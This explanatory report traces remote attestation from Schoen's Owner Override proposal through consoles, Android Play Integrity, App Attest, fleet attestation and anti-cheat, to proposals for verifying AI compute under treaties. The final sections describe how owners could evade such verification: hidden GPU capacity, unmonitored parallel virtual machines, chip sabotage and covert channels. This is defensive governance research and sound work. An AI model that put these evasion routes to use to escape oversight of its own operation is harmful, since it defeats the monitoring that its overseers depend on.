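Schoen proposed a remedy he called Owner Override. It lets an owner who is physically present at the computer issue an attestation that differs from the machine's true state. After entering their credentials, the owner chooses which operating system, programs and drivers to report. This works only if the verifier cannot distinguish the result from an ordinary attestation.

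Malware would still be detectable because a virus is not physically present and does not have the owner's credentials, so it could not make the TPM report a false state. Unless the owner deliberately intervened, the TPM would report the true state, including any program that a virus had changed. Outsiders could then use attestation to learn whether software had changed, in Schoen's words, "without your knowledge", but the owner could keep deliberate changes secret.

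A company could still police its own PCs, because it is the owner and holds the credentials, while its employees are only users. An employee who installed a forbidden program could not use the override to hide it.

Schoen acknowledged that his proposal would rule out some uses of attestation. A game server could no longer use it to stop cheating, because a player could run an altered game and report the approved one. Projects such as SETI@home, which spread a large computation over volunteers' PCs, could not use it to verify that volunteers had run the right program. No one could control what happened to confidential data after sending it to an adversary's computer. Schoen thought these losses acceptable because ordinary PCs had never offered such guarantees.

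Princeton CITP's *Fixing Trusted Computing* welcomed the override as a way to remove most of the harm and keep most of the security. Schoen acknowledged in 2004 that its user interface needed research that nobody had yet done. This is a serious gap because malware that cannot press a button may still persuade the owner to press it. He also suggested giving the owner a copy of the TPM's attestation key, which would have a similar effect with fewer changes to the specification, but a key that exists outside the chip is easier for malware to steal.

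Schoen described the override only for attestations. He did not explain how an owner would open a file that a program had sealed so that no other program could read it. His remedy is therefore better suited to the website that rejects a browser than to Anderson's example of locked documents.

### A bank that demands an approved browser

Schoen mentioned online banks that claimed to require Microsoft's browser. Suppose that a bank accepts only browser A, and a customer prefers browser B.

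Suppose a bank accepts only browser A, and a customer uses browser B. Without attestation, the bank relies on what the browser reports about itself, so the customer can set B to identify itself as A and get in. A copy of A altered by a virus also identifies itself as A, so the bank does not detect the virus either.

With plain attestation, the event log contains B's hash, which is not among the bank's reference values, so the bank refuses the connection. It also refuses if the customer declines to attest. The bank rejects an altered copy of A too, which protects both the bank and the customer.

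With Owner Override, the customer enters the owner's credentials at the PC and tells the TPM to report A. The quote is correctly signed and contains the bank's nonce, and the bank accepts it. Another customer who uses A without the override still gets a warning if a virus alters A.

| Situation | No attestation | Plain attestation | Attestation with override |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The customer deliberately uses B | Bank accepts | Bank refuses | Bank accepts if the customer overrides |
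| A virus has altered A, and the customer does not know | Bank accepts | Bank refuses | Bank refuses |
| A virus has altered B, and the customer overrides to report A | Bank accepts | Bank refuses | Bank accepts |

The last row shows a drawback that Schoen did not discuss. While the override is active, the bank sees the values the customer chose even if a virus has changed B, so the customer loses the bank's help in detecting the virus. A more careful design could tie the override to one exact version of B and cancel it if B changed, but the customer would then have to renew it after every update.

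### What governments asked for

In August 2002, Germany's federal office for information security set up a 17-person project group on the TPM and Palladium. In *Auswirkungen des „Trusted Platform Module“ und der Software „Palladium“* (2003), a reply to questions from opposition members of parliament, the German federal government (Bundesregierung) saw a danger of far-reaching censorship if an external authority could decide how people handled their documents. It also warned that licensing costs could keep small software companies and open-source projects out of the market. The government wanted manufacturers to give users alone full control of their computers, and it would not use Palladium in the federal administration unless it could verify the necessary software. But it saw no factual grounds at that point to fear that foreign companies would gain significant control over German systems.

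Anderson spoke at a symposium that Germany's economics ministry held in Berlin in July 2003. *Sicherheitstechnische Forderungen an TCG und Palladium* (Müller-Maguhn, 2003), a list of demands presented there, began with the demand that users have complete control over all stored keys.

Later that year the interior and economics ministries issued more detailed comments, which the legal scholar Stefan Bechtold summarised for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS, 2004). The ministries asked that every key people need for their software and data be transferable to another machine. They also asked for a hardware switch to deactivate the TPM, an arbitration council for disputes, and a way for a machine to prove that its TPM was genuine without identifying itself. They warned against using the technology to keep competitors out, but did not endorse Owner Override.

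Bechtold approved of that restraint. Writing for Stanford CIS (2003), he had compared the override with a legal rule against misusing attestation and could not decide between them. A court applying such a rule would struggle to recognise an anti-competitive motive behind a security justification. An override would not require that judgement, but it would also disable legitimate uses of attestation.

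The Article 29 Working Party, which advised the European Union on data protection, met representatives of the Trusted Computing Group several times in 2003. Its *Working Document on Trusted Computing Platforms* (2004) rejected the claim by some Trusted Computing Group members that individuals had a free and full choice about using the TPM. At work, the employer is the TPM's owner and decides for the employee. At home, people could still choose a PC without the chip, but the Working Party expected the TPM to become a de facto standard that people would need to take part in the information society.

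Version 1.2 of the TPM specification met some of the officials' requests:

| Request or concern | Change | What remained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proving that a TPM is genuine without identifying it | Direct Anonymous Attestation, a signature scheme for this purpose | Applications could still choose a method that relies on a trusted third party |
| The owner's power over other users | The owner can delegate some functions to users | The owner decides whether to delegate |
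| Keys that outsiders generate and might copy | The TPM can generate its non-exportable keys on the chip | The ministries' demand was only partly met |

The Article 29 Working Party wrote that the group had adopted several of its suggestions, so there is good evidence that the Working Party influenced version 1.2. The only evidence that the ministries did too is that the result matched their requests. The changes mostly concerned privacy and key management. None of them let an owner misreport the machine's software, the change Schoen wanted.

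The Trusted Computing Group's final principles, which Bechtold reviewed for Stanford CIS (2005), called coercion "not an appropriate use" of the technology and said that applications should disclose the security goals behind their demands. The group admitted that it could do little to stop a determined company. It owned no patents that manufacturers needed, so it could not impose conditions through licences. Bechtold thought the document was perhaps the best such an organisation could produce, but it gave owners who faced coercion no remedy.

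### When the verifier distrusts the owner

Members of the Trusted Computing Group objected that owners sometimes want their machines to enforce rules against them. A company that receives a partner's trade secrets may want to prove that its PCs will not leak them, and the proof is worth less if the company can override it. Anderson reports that Roger Needham, who directed Microsoft's research in Europe, similarly argued that it can be right to constrain a user, for example to stop people from altering a car's odometer before a sale.

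In response to this objection, Schoen looked for designs that would serve such partners without exposing the public to coercion. In one, independent third parties would certify TPMs so that only named organisations could verify one another's machines, though he had not worked out a mechanism for this. In another, attestations would be slow to check. The TPM would add a secret random number to the register values before signing them, and the verifier would have to search for that number. If each search took an hour of computing, a company could check twenty of its partner's PCs in twenty hours, but checking ten million customers once would take more than 1,100 years of computing. A large company could shorten the wait by using many computers at once, so Schoen also suggested puzzles whose steps must be done in sequence.

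Unlike Owner Override, these designs would keep the attestation truthful. If the hardware is sound, a valid quote for approved software normally means that the machine loaded that software. Under Owner Override, it could also mean that the owner just wanted the verifier to believe so. A bank checking for viruses can accept that uncertainty, because its customers don't want viruses either. But a verifier who suspects the owner, such as a state inspecting an AI company's servers, needs the quote to rule out a false report by the owner, and Owner Override removes that guarantee.

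## The case from practice: consoles, phones and company-managed PCs

Banks and film studios never got ordinary PCs to attest to them on any scale, but remote attestation became routine elsewhere. Game consoles attest to their makers' networks, phones to the companies behind apps, and office laptops to employers. One explanation is that attestation works where a single party controls the hardware, the software and the verification. That party knows every valid version because it made them all, and it doesn't have to persuade anyone else to accept its judgement. Consoles fit this description almost perfectly, but attestation is also routine on phones and company PCs, which fit it less well.

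### Game consoles

A console maker designs the hardware, approves every program the console may run and operates the network that players connect to. The console blocks unapproved software from starting. Some owners get around this block, so when a console connects to the network, it identifies itself with a key from the factory and the maker's servers look for signs of tampering. The maker can easily keep reference values because it can require every console to install the current system software before going online.

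A console that fails the check loses access to the online service. In November 2009 Microsoft banned modified Xbox 360s from its network, up to a million of them according to press reports, though their owners could still play offline. Sony had a worse problem in January 2011, when a key for signing PlayStation 3 software became public and other people could sign programs that the consoles would accept as Sony's. Sony sued those it held responsible, issued new system software and threatened to ban modified consoles from its network.

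Both companies stayed in business, because a console maker only has to keep most of its customers buying games. A console's security guards against its owner, as critics of trusted computing had feared, but buyers know that a console runs only approved games.

### Android: hardware evidence and Google's verdict

Android phones offer two kinds of attestation. With hardware key attestation, the company behind an app checks the phone's evidence itself. With Play Integrity, Google checks it and sends the company a verdict.

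Hardware key attestation works as follows:

1. The app's server sends the phone a random challenge.
2. The app asks the phone's protected hardware, usually a TEE, to create a new key pair.
3. The hardware signs a certificate for the new key. The certificate includes the challenge, the app's identity, the state of the bootloader, the date of the last security update and a fingerprint of the key that verifies the operating system.
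4. The server follows the chain of certificates up to Google's root key. Google's *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation* also tells it to check every key in the chain against a list of revoked keys.

The fingerprint in step 3 stays the same when an update changes the system's hash, which saves the verifier a great deal of work. GrapheneOS, for example, is a privacy-focused version of Android from an independent project. According to its *Attestation compatibility guide*, an app company that wants to accept it needs only 21 fingerprints, one for each supported model. But the verifier has to trust whoever holds the signing key.

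Google has required this feature on new phones since Android 8, and *Towards Interoperable Enclave Attestation* calls it the most widespread form of attestation for protected hardware areas. However, few apps use it directly. *KeyDroid* (2025) found that apps requested attestation for 0.98% of the keys they created. Use was even lower in January 2021, when a scan of 112,886 apps found only five that used it.

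Google steers developers towards Play Integrity, which it introduced in 2022 to replace an older service called SafetyNet. Google's servers evaluate evidence from the phone and return a signed and encrypted token for the app's server. The token reports whether the app is an unmodified copy that Google Play recognises, whether the user got it from Google Play, and how far Google vouches for the phone. Google's *Improved verdicts in Android 13 and later devices* describes three levels for phones, which Google tightened in May 2025:

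| Level | What Google requires on Android 13 or later | Estimated drop in passing responses after the change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Basic | A physical device with key attestation; the bootloader may be unlocked | About 0.4% |
| Device | A locked bootloader and a certified system image from the phone's maker | About 0.4% |
| Strong | The device level, plus security updates for every part of the system within the last year | About 14.5% |

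These figures show the effect of the new rules, not the total share of phones that fail. The large drop at the strong level came from the new requirement for recent updates. A phone can therefore fail because its maker has stopped issuing updates, even if its owner has changed nothing.

The app company, not Google, decides how to respond when a phone fails the check. Elliott and Lynch (2025), in *Stronger threat detection, simpler integration*, advise companies to collect verdicts for a while before acting on them. A company can then ask users of less trusted phones for extra proof of identity, or put them together on the same game server, instead of refusing them.

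Elliott and Lynch, who work at Google, report that apps with Play Integrity features see 80% less unauthorised use on average than other apps. Companies that adopt the service probably take other precautions too, so Play Integrity may not explain the whole difference.

Most Android apps don't use attestation. In *AttestLens*, MacDonald and Herwig (2026) searched 125,421 apps for traces of Play Integrity or SafetyNet and found neither in roughly 90% of them.

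| Kind of app | Apps examined | No trace of either service | Some trace of Play Integrity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Over a million downloads | 69,312 | 86.7% | 9.3% |
| Banking | 12,847 | 89.7% | 2.5% |
| Government | 814 | 87.2% | 2.0% |
| Games | 20,000 | 95.0% | 1.2% |

The study counted apps, not users, and many of the apps were old or obscure, so these percentages understate how often a phone owner encounters attestation. But an app may contain the code without refusing service to anyone. Three quarters of the banking apps with any trace of attestation used only SafetyNet, which Google had shut down three months before the researchers collected the apps. MacDonald and Herwig infer that these apps either do not need the check for their main functions or let the user in when it fails.

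### When Android's attestation keys leak

Phone makers originally installed attestation keys at the factory and put the same key on many phones, so that verifiers could not use it to identify an individual phone. Google (2019) listed accidental disclosure, mishandling and suspected extraction by an attacker as reasons to revoke a key. It also announced a new revocation system because the standard one had proved too inflexible.

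Some of these keys have leaked. A-SIT Plus' *Leaked Keyboxes* explains that the false attestations they make possible look valid until the keys are revoked. Revocation also hurts people who did nothing wrong. Owners of phones with a revoked key lose the services that depend on it, as XDA Developers' *Google's Remote Key Provisioning will be mandated in Android 13* points out.

Google responded by supplying attestation certificates over the internet, which it made mandatory with Android 13. It can now replace a phone's credentials after a leak without permanently cutting the phone off. The new system moved to a new root key in 2026, and according to Bayton's *Key attestation root certificate change*, any verifier that had not added the new root by 10 April began rejecting most modern Android phones. Verifiers also have to keep the old root indefinitely for older phones. Google handled the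 change for companies that use Play Integrity. This helps explain why developers prefer Google's verdict to checking the evidence themselves.

### Apple's App Attest

Apple makes the phone, the processor and the operating system, so it has fewer combinations of hardware and software to support than Google. Its App Attest service, introduced in 2020, lets an app create a key in the phone's security processor. Apple certifies that the key belongs to a genuine Apple device and to a particular app, and the developer's server checks the certificate against the app identifier it expects. The app then signs important requests with the same key, and a counter lets the server detect repeated ones.

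Developers who use App Attest don't need a list of operating system versions. But App Attest cannot reliably detect a compromised operating system, and Apple presents it as one of several signs of fraud. Apple also gives developers an estimate of how many keys a device has recently had certified, because a phone that requests a great many may be serving many fraudulent users. As with Play Integrity, the developer decides whether to refuse a request that fails the check.

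### Company fleets

A company that attests its own PCs is both owner and verifier. It suspects intruders and careless employees, not itself.

In Windows device health attestation, a Microsoft service checks a PC's boot log and TPM quote. It then reports settings to the company's management software, such as whether Secure Boot and disk encryption were on and whether the PC started in a debugging mode. The company compares the report with its own policy, and a PC that fails may lose access to e-mail or shared files until somebody repairs it. Because the company checks only a few settings, it doesn't need to recognise every version of every driver.

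Keylime, the open-source attestation service, can apply much stricter checks. In the setup described by SUSE, a Linux vendor, the verifier repeatedly requests a quote and the logs from each server, and compares the file hashes with a list of files approved by the company running the servers. If any hash is not on the list, the verifier treats the server as unsafe and triggers a revocation event. The company can then raise an alarm or withhold the keys to an encrypted database. A legitimate update missing from the list has the same effect as an intruder's program.

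Companies can keep such a list because they choose what to install, but it still takes a lot of work. In *Remote Attestation*, Wisehart (2026) calls measuring every boot step on every machine "a tremendous undertaking" because it affects how a company builds and distributes its firmware and kernels. He recommends refusing network certificates to servers that fail attestation, so that the company's other systems will not communicate with them. He leaves attacks after startup to other security software.

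Even companies have been slow to adopt hardware attestation. *Evolution of Remote Attestation* (Wegscheider, Hilbig and Schreck) reviewed 110 papers from 2020 to 2025 and concluded that its use remained limited in systems that decide who may access company resources. Many such systems still rely on reports from the device's own software, which a compromised operating system can falsify. The review also found a significant gap for employee-owned devices. Fleet attestation seems workable largely because employers have authority over the machines.

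### PC games bring attestation back to private owners

Some game companies apply similar checks to PCs that belong to their customers. Cheating programs increasingly start before the game's anti-cheat software, or run at a deeper level of the system, where they can hide from it. Requiring Secure Boot and a TPM makes this harder. Riot Games began requiring both for its shooter *Valorant* on Windows 11 in 2021, and new *Battlefield* and *Call of Duty* releases made such requirements familiar to a much larger audience in the autumn of 2025.

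Activision, the publisher of *Call of Duty*, went further than asking Windows whether Secure Boot is on, which is not remote attestation. It used Microsoft's Azure Attestation service to check evidence from the TPMs in players' PCs, and it acts on the result. The reference values cover how the PC started, not every program on it, so a player can install almost anything and still pass. A player who fails cannot join the protected matches.

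This is close to what Schoen expected of attestation on PCs, with a company refusing service to customers who start their own machines in a way it doesn't approve. It also excludes honest players who prefer Linux or whose computers lack the required features. But other players want cheaters kept out, so the game companies have some support that a bank insisting on its favourite browser would not have had.

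The checks reduce cheating but do not end it. In December 2025 Riot announced that some motherboards had reported a memory protection feature as active when it had not started properly. The manufacturers issued new firmware, and Riot began requiring some players to install it before they could play.

### Alternative systems and locked doors

Critics predicted that attestation would shut out unapproved software, and for some phone owners it has. GrapheneOS can pass hardware key attestation under its own signing key, but it cannot get Play Integrity's device verdict because Google has not certified it.

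In June 2026 CyberInsider, a security news site, reported that Volkswagen owners who used GrapheneOS could no longer sign in to the company's app or control their cars with it. In a letter that one owner posted in the forum thread *Volkswagen app*, the company confirmed that login required Play Integrity and said it planned no exception for uncertified systems. Consumer Rights Wiki's *Google Play Integrity locks out alternative operating systems* (2026) records similar complaints about the European Union's digital identity wallet and its age-verification app.

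Governments have made different choices about Play Integrity. According to Waag, a Dutch research organisation, the Netherlands and Italy require it for their identity wallets. The EU's technical framework only recommends such services. Switzerland dropped Play Integrity over concerns about data protection and freedom of choice, and uses Android's own attestation instead. The Swiss government's login service, AGOV (2026), promised a version of its app that works on GrapheneOS from the end of the year.

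Volkswagen could have done the same. GrapheneOS says Hyundai and Kia added support for it using another verification method. The obstacle is mostly the cost of approving less popular platforms, as Schoen predicted in 2004. Supporting GrapheneOS directly means maintaining a second set of checks for a small group of customers.

The lock-out is far from complete. GrapheneOS describes app compatibility as "generally excellent", with Play Integrity among the exceptions, and PrivSec.dev's *Maintained Compatibility List for International Banking Apps* lists banking apps that users have found to work. This agrees with MacDonald and Herwig's finding that most banking apps contain no trace of Play Integrity. But that doesn't much help an owner whose own bank's app doesn't work.

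These cases are much closer to Schoen's example of the bank that accepts only one browser than to Anderson's prediction that authorities would delete documents from other people's machines.

### Competition complaints in late 2026

The GrapheneOS project argues that Play Integrity protects Google's business more than it protects apps. It points out that Google still passes some certified phones whose hardware attestation is broken, but fails GrapheneOS, which the project considers more secure. The project has an obvious interest in the dispute, but the comparison is a fair test of whether Google's device verdict measures security. The verdict measures certification, so a certified phone with poor security can pass.

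Waag calls Play Integrity a clear violation of the EU's Digital Markets Act, which restricts how the largest platforms may treat competitors. European Commission staff promised to take one user's complaint into account but announced no action, according to a reply the user posted under the title *I complained to the European Comission Digital Markets Act Team*. The binding measures for Android that the European Commission (2026) issued in July concern access for rival AI services.

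Also in July, the EU's highest court dismissed Google's final appeal against a €4.1 billion antitrust fine over Android (Stanciuc, 2026, *Google loses final appeal over record €4.1 billion EU Android fine*). The case began eight years earlier and dealt with Google's agreements with phone makers, including limits on selling phones with alternative versions of Android. It was not about Play Integrity, but because it covered those limits, it gives critics a precedent for a related complaint.

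The dispute escalated in November, when GrapheneOS alleged that Google was threatening phone makers who might work with the project (Simons, 2026, *GrapheneOS claims Google is now waging war against it*). GrapheneOS also called Play Integrity illegal and said it wanted to talk to the US attorney general. Google had not responded when the article appeared.

### Web Environment Integrity

In 2023 Google engineers proposed Web Environment Integrity, which would have extended attestation to the web. A website could request, through the browser, a signed token in which an attester, such as Google Play on an Android phone, stated whether the browser was running in a genuine environment. The engineers wanted to help websites detect bots, fake advertising clicks and cheating in games.

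They also saw that websites might turn away everyone without a token. One remedy they suggested was for browsers to withhold the token at random in a small share of cases, so that a website that insisted on one would lose some ordinary visitors. Like Owner Override, this would have made it harder for a company to enforce attestation, but it would not have required any false statements.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, immediately opposed the proposal, as did the makers of the Brave and Vivaldi browsers. They objected that it would let a few large companies decide which browsers and operating systems could use the web. In November 2023 Google dropped the proposal in favour of a narrower plan for media players embedded in Android apps.

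The web had no single owner who could impose the change, and rival browser makers could refuse to take part. An app company can adopt Play Integrity without anyone else's agreement. That difference probably mattered more than any technical one, because Apple had met much less opposition when it introduced a comparable token for websites in 2022, mainly to let users skip CAPTCHAs.

### What the successful deployments have in common

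Five conditions recur. The table shows how far each deployment meets them.

| Deployment | Few software images | One signer | Verifier is the vendor or employer | Can refuse service | Tolerates some cheating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consoles | Yes | Yes | Yes, the vendor | Yes | Yes |
| Play Integrity | No | No, but Google certifies the phones | Google judges, and the app company decides | Yes | Yes |
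| App Attest | Yes | Yes | Apple certifies, and the app company decides | Yes | Yes |
| Windows fleets | Partly | Microsoft for the core system | Yes, the employer | Yes | Partly |
| Keylime fleets | If the company standardises them | Often the company or its Linux supplier | Yes, the company | Yes | Partly |
| PC games | No | Microsoft for the core system | Microsoft checks, and the game company decides | Yes | Yes |

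Only consoles fully meet all five, so one party does not always have to control everything. Android phones come from many makers in many versions. Google handles this variety by trusting a limited set of signing keys, and app companies rely on Google. On PCs, game companies check little beyond the startup process. A deployment therefore does not have to be limited to a few software images if the verifier accepts someone else's signature or checks less of the system.

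Every verifier in the table can withhold something the owner wants. This gives owners a reason to keep their machines in an acceptable state, and companies a reason to pay for the checks.

They can also all survive some mistakes. An app company that accepts a few phones with leaked keys loses some money to fraud, and it has other ways to catch the culprits. A state checking whether a rival is secretly training a powerful AI model has much less room for error, because a single undetected violation could defeat the purpose of the agreement.

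### What an outside party does not learn

Play Integrity gives an app company Google's conclusion without the evidence behind it. The device verdict means that the phone started a system image Google recognises as certified. It does not cover what the system does with the owner's data, and someone who distrusts Google cannot repeat the assessment. Hardware key attestation provides more of the evidence, but its certificate chain still ends at Google's root key.

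A business partner who sees a Keylime report that every server in a company's fleet has passed learns only that the servers match the company's own list of approved files. To check more, the partner would have to run a separate verifier, judge the files on that list, confirm which physical machine each TPM is in, and find out whether the company owns other servers that it never enrolled.

For rented cloud servers, the evidence may come from a virtual TPM, software that the cloud provider runs. According to Keylime, there is no certification programme for virtual TPMs, so a customer typically has only the provider's word that one behaves correctly. That may be enough for a customer who already trusts the provider, but it is of little use to a government or competitor that wants to verify the provider itself.

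## Four views on attestation for AI verification

An outsider may want to check which model an AI company used to answer a request, which code ran on a cluster of servers, and whether a training run stayed within agreed limits. The company would declare its work, and the verifier would test the declarations. In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, a study from a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Gloria Z (2026) writes that the verifier has to establish that the declarations are accurate, that the declared work follows the rules, and that nothing substantial is missing.

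The last requirement is the hardest. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 GPUs, the processors that do most AI computation, and each performs 10¹⁵ operations per second. If the owner hides 1% of that capacity, the hidden part performs 10¹⁷ operations per second. In about 116 days it reaches 10²⁴ operations, the strict threshold in MIRI's proposed treaty, so even a small gap in the declarations could conceal a serious violation.

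People disagree about how much attestation can contribute. Some would build on today's TEEs, and others would settle for hardware that reveals tampering. A third group wants to avoid relying on the AI chips at all. A fourth, following Stallman, objects to hardware that reports on its owner.

### Build on TEEs now

The case for TEEs starts with their ability to run ordinary software in confidential virtual machines, which Google, Microsoft and Tencent already rent out. Earlier TEEs, such as Intel's SGX and ARM's TrustZone, offered little protected memory and needed specially written software. The need to rewrite programs, which contributed most to Palladium's failure, has largely gone.

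Attestation is also in demand. Apple, Google, WhatsApp and a smaller company called Tinfoil have built AI services on attested servers to show users that the company cannot read their conversations. The user's app checks the server's attestation and then opens an encrypted channel into the TEE. This reverses the pattern of the PC era, when companies mostly wanted to verify their customers' machines.

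Gloria Z proposes that an auditor could make much the same check:

1. The company lets the auditor examine its inference software, which runs a trained model to answer requests. It records each release in a transparency log, a public record that nobody can alter unnoticed.
2. The software contains the agreed rules. For example, it might pass every request through a safety filter and keep a tamper-evident account of the computation it performs.
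3. When a server starts, it measures this software and collects separate attestations from its GPUs.
4. The server receives the key to decrypt the model only after the model's provider has checked the attestation.
5. The auditor requests a fresh attestation and compares it with the published release.

The auditor learns which rules the software applies without reading anyone's conversation.

For training, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes chips that count their own activity, for instance in clock cycles, and sign the total. A regulator could add up the totals to see whether a run passed a threshold. A TEE might also let a developer prove that it had avoided a certain dataset or carried out a safety test. The paper grew out of a workshop in August 2024 and calls for research more than for immediate deployment.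 It points out that the user may be the attacker here, whereas chip security has traditionally protected users from attackers.

Large models also need many GPUs at once, so the protection has to cover the links between them. Nvidia's H100 chip encrypts its connection to the server's main processor, but O'Gara and colleagues expected the faster links between GPUs to need encryption hardware of their own. Harack, Trager and colleagues write in *Verification for International AI Governance* that Nvidia advertised its next generation, Blackwell, as able to protect work across large clusters with little loss of speed.

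Gloria Z has reservations about attestation. AMD, Intel and Nvidia certify the keys in their own chips, and anyone able to certify a key could sign a false attestation without having a chip. Outsiders cannot inspect how the chips were designed and made. Measurements can also omit important information. When the security firm Trail of Bits audited WhatsApp's design, it found that settings outside the measured software could change what the software did. IBM's Linux system had a similar gap with configuration files.

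An owner could also start a second confidential virtual machine on the same server, running a different model without monitoring. The first machine would still produce a correct attestation, and it could not detect the second because TEEs are designed to isolate such machines from each other.

The proposal works best when the owner wants to sell privacy and so has a reason to cooperate. For this owner, the main threat is a dishonest employee or cloud provider. In a treaty, the owner may be a state with its own laboratories and influence over chip makers, and Gloria Z concedes that companies gain little by defending against such an adversary. The study still treats most known attacks as fixable. The study would be wrong about treaties if hostile owners could keep extracting keys from new generations of chips, or if nobody could limit the work done outside the attested machines.

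Supporters of attestation can conclude that on the PC it lacked paying customers and convenient software, and that AI now has both. That is a good reason to expect more attested AI services, but customers' demand for privacy does not give a state a reason to stop cheating.

### Aim for evidence of tampering

No chip is safe from a state that owns it and has a good laboratory. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that a treaty can still rely on hardware if attacks are expensive or leave evidence. How much protection it needs depends on the adversary:

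| Adversary | Likely attacks | What the hardware has to achieve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A company avoiding rules or fees | Altered firmware, disguised workloads | Make cheating cost more than compliance |
| A well-funded group outside government | Reading keys from a chip's power use, disturbing its voltage | Make cheating cost more than compliance |
| A state | Editing circuits with an ion beam, sabotaging the design or factory | Leave signs that inspectors can find |

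The argument depends on scale. A state laboratory can open a chip and alter its circuits, but large training runs use thousands of chips, and altering that many would be impractical. Ansari compares the arrangement to the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which cannot physically prevent a country from diverting nuclear material but uses accounts of declared material, inspections, surveillance and environmental samples to make detection likely.

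Harack and colleagues describe how inspectors might do something similar in a data centre. They could check the hardware when it is installed, watch it with cameras and other sensors, and return for surprise visits. They could also glue glitter to each chip and photograph the pattern as a simple form of identification. The verifier could send the chips a cryptographic challenge every few seconds, so that taking one away to work on it would interrupt its replies. But AI chips often break down, so a missing reply would not prove tampering.

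Palladium's designers expected that only something like a physical inspection would reveal that a key had been secretly extracted. Inspecting millions of home PCs was impractical, but a treaty could give inspectors access to data centres. For Ansari, the lesson of the PC era is that robust TEEs are hard to make, as SGX's long series of security flaws shows.

This approach works only if the owner has agreed to inspections and wants to avoid being caught. It can't restrain a state that is ready to break the treaty openly. It is also limited by the differences between AI and nuclear weapons, since chips do not emit radiation that a border detector could pick up, and a finished model is a file that someone can copy.

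The scale argument is weaker than it looks, because some attacks need only a few altered chips. O'Gara and colleagues describe how a small number of compromised devices could carry training data between supposedly separate clusters. A copied key could let one chip impersonate another in a different place. Inspectors cannot rule out such attacks by examining a sample of chips. According to Harack and colleagues, nobody can map an advanced chip's tens of billions of transistors without destroying it, or prove that two such chips are identical. Ansari recognises that sabotage at the factory is the more serious threat from states, since it could affect an entire production run. If such sabotage left no detectable trace, the case for tamper evidence would fail against states, the most important adversary.

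Time is another difficulty. Of the 20 mechanisms that Ansari reviews, several of the most useful for a treaty are among the least developed. Physical inspection is ready now, but on-chip meters would need 18 months to four years of development and then about four more years to spread. By then, advanced chip manufacturing may be less concentrated, which would make it harder to require the meters in new chips.

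### Do without chips that both sides trust

Cankaya, a researcher at MIRI, thinks rivals should stop trying to build an advanced chip that they can both trust. Researchers have shown that a factory can sabotage a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon, and this change is almost impossible to see even with an electron microscope. Arms-control specialists spent three decades trying to develop mutually trusted electronics for nuclear inspections and succeeded only with very simple devices.

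Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes watching the network cables instead. The only parts that both sides have to trust are simple ones they can inspect, such as optical splitters, one-way links and enclosures. Each side otherwise relies on its own devices and checks the output of the other's. A customer's request would pass through the system like this:

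1. The request enters a group of AI servers, and the answer comes back over the same cable. A tap on the cable hashes all the traffic, without knowing what any of it means.
2. The tap sends out only the hashes. The signal is split so that the owner and the verifier both receive it, and the owner recomputes the hashes to make sure that the tap is not leaking anything else.
3. The owner keeps the original traffic, or whatever is needed to reproduce it exactly.
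4. Later, the verifier chooses some of the hashes at random. The owner must enter the matching traffic into an isolated group of computers in its own building, together with the model, software versions and other details of the computation.
5. Three sets of computers, trusted respectively by the owner, the verifier and a third party, rerun the computation. They check the answer against the record and the model against a list of permitted ones.
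6. If all three agree, they release a short verdict. The verifier never sees the request, the answer or the model.

The hashes protect the owner's records much as a TPM register protects an event log. But a TPM's verifier has to trust the TPM's manufacturer, while here the owner and verifier can check each other's work.

Rerunning an AI model takes fast processors, which are too complex to trust. Cankaya proposes giving such a processor the inputs but not the answer that the owner recorded. A small trusted computer then compares the processor's answer with the recorded one. A sabotaged processor could not simply return the recorded answer, because it would not have access to it.

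Random checks keep the cost down. If a fraction *p* of the records is false and the verifier checks *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

| Records checked | Chance of detection if 1% are false | Chance of detection if 0.1% are false |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 95.1% | 25.9% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63.2% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95.0% |

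These figures assume that a check always recognises a false record. They do not depend on the size of the data centre. In the earlier example, 300 checks would probably expose the hidden 1% of computing if it produced 1% of the records. An owner who hid only 0.1% would be harder to catch but would need more than three years to reach 10²⁴ operations.

Sampling cannot catch traffic that never passes through a tap. An owner might send data by radio or along a power line, so the design also needs shielding, jamming and guards. Cankaya expects that these measures could limit secret communication to less than a few kilobits per second, but not stop it. The paper leaves open whether anyone could do useful AI work through such a narrow channel.

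The owner must admit the taps and guards, preserve its records and run its models so that others can reproduce the results exactly. Cankaya relies on this much cooperation but still assumes that the owner will cheat if it can do so secretly. The system deters cheating when the chance of detection, multiplied by the loss from being caught, exceeds the expected gain.

The paper is a working draft that asks experts to find its mistakes, and it says where they might be. Nobody knows whether rerunning a real AI cluster's declared work can account for all the traffic leaving it. A mismatch might mean cheating, faulty equipment or a cosmic ray, and the two sides would need an agreed way to tell which. If innocent mismatches turned out to be common, a cheater could always blame the equipment, which would damage the proposal more than a flaw in any one device.

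Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually replace the isolated computers. They would let the owner prove mathematically that a computation was correct without revealing the data. But they are still slow to produce. In one test that Cankaya cites, proving one pass of 2,048 tokens (short pieces of text) through a model with 13 billion parameters took 803 seconds on one GPU.

Harack and colleagues favour using network taps and confidential computing in parallel. The two would have separate roots of trust, so one stolen key would not defeat both. They think equipment outside the AI chips could be ready after as little as several months of concentrated work, while new features on the chips would take several years. They also say the cost and difficulty of the taps need more research. Their design sends the sampled data to a neutral data centre that the parties build and guard together, but Cankaya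 wants confidential data to stay in the owner's building, even when encrypted.

They also suggest a way to give the verifier some of the leverage that console makers have. Before a new model left the servers, it would be locked with two keys, one from the owner and one from the verifier, who would hand over the second key after the checks. But enforcing the double lock would require confidential computing or new hardware, which would bring back some of the reliance on chips that the taps were meant to avoid.

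### Reject the foundation

Stallman's objection to computers that disobey their owners also applies to AI chips that hold keys their owners cannot read. On this view, better security makes the problem worse because owners are less able to resist.

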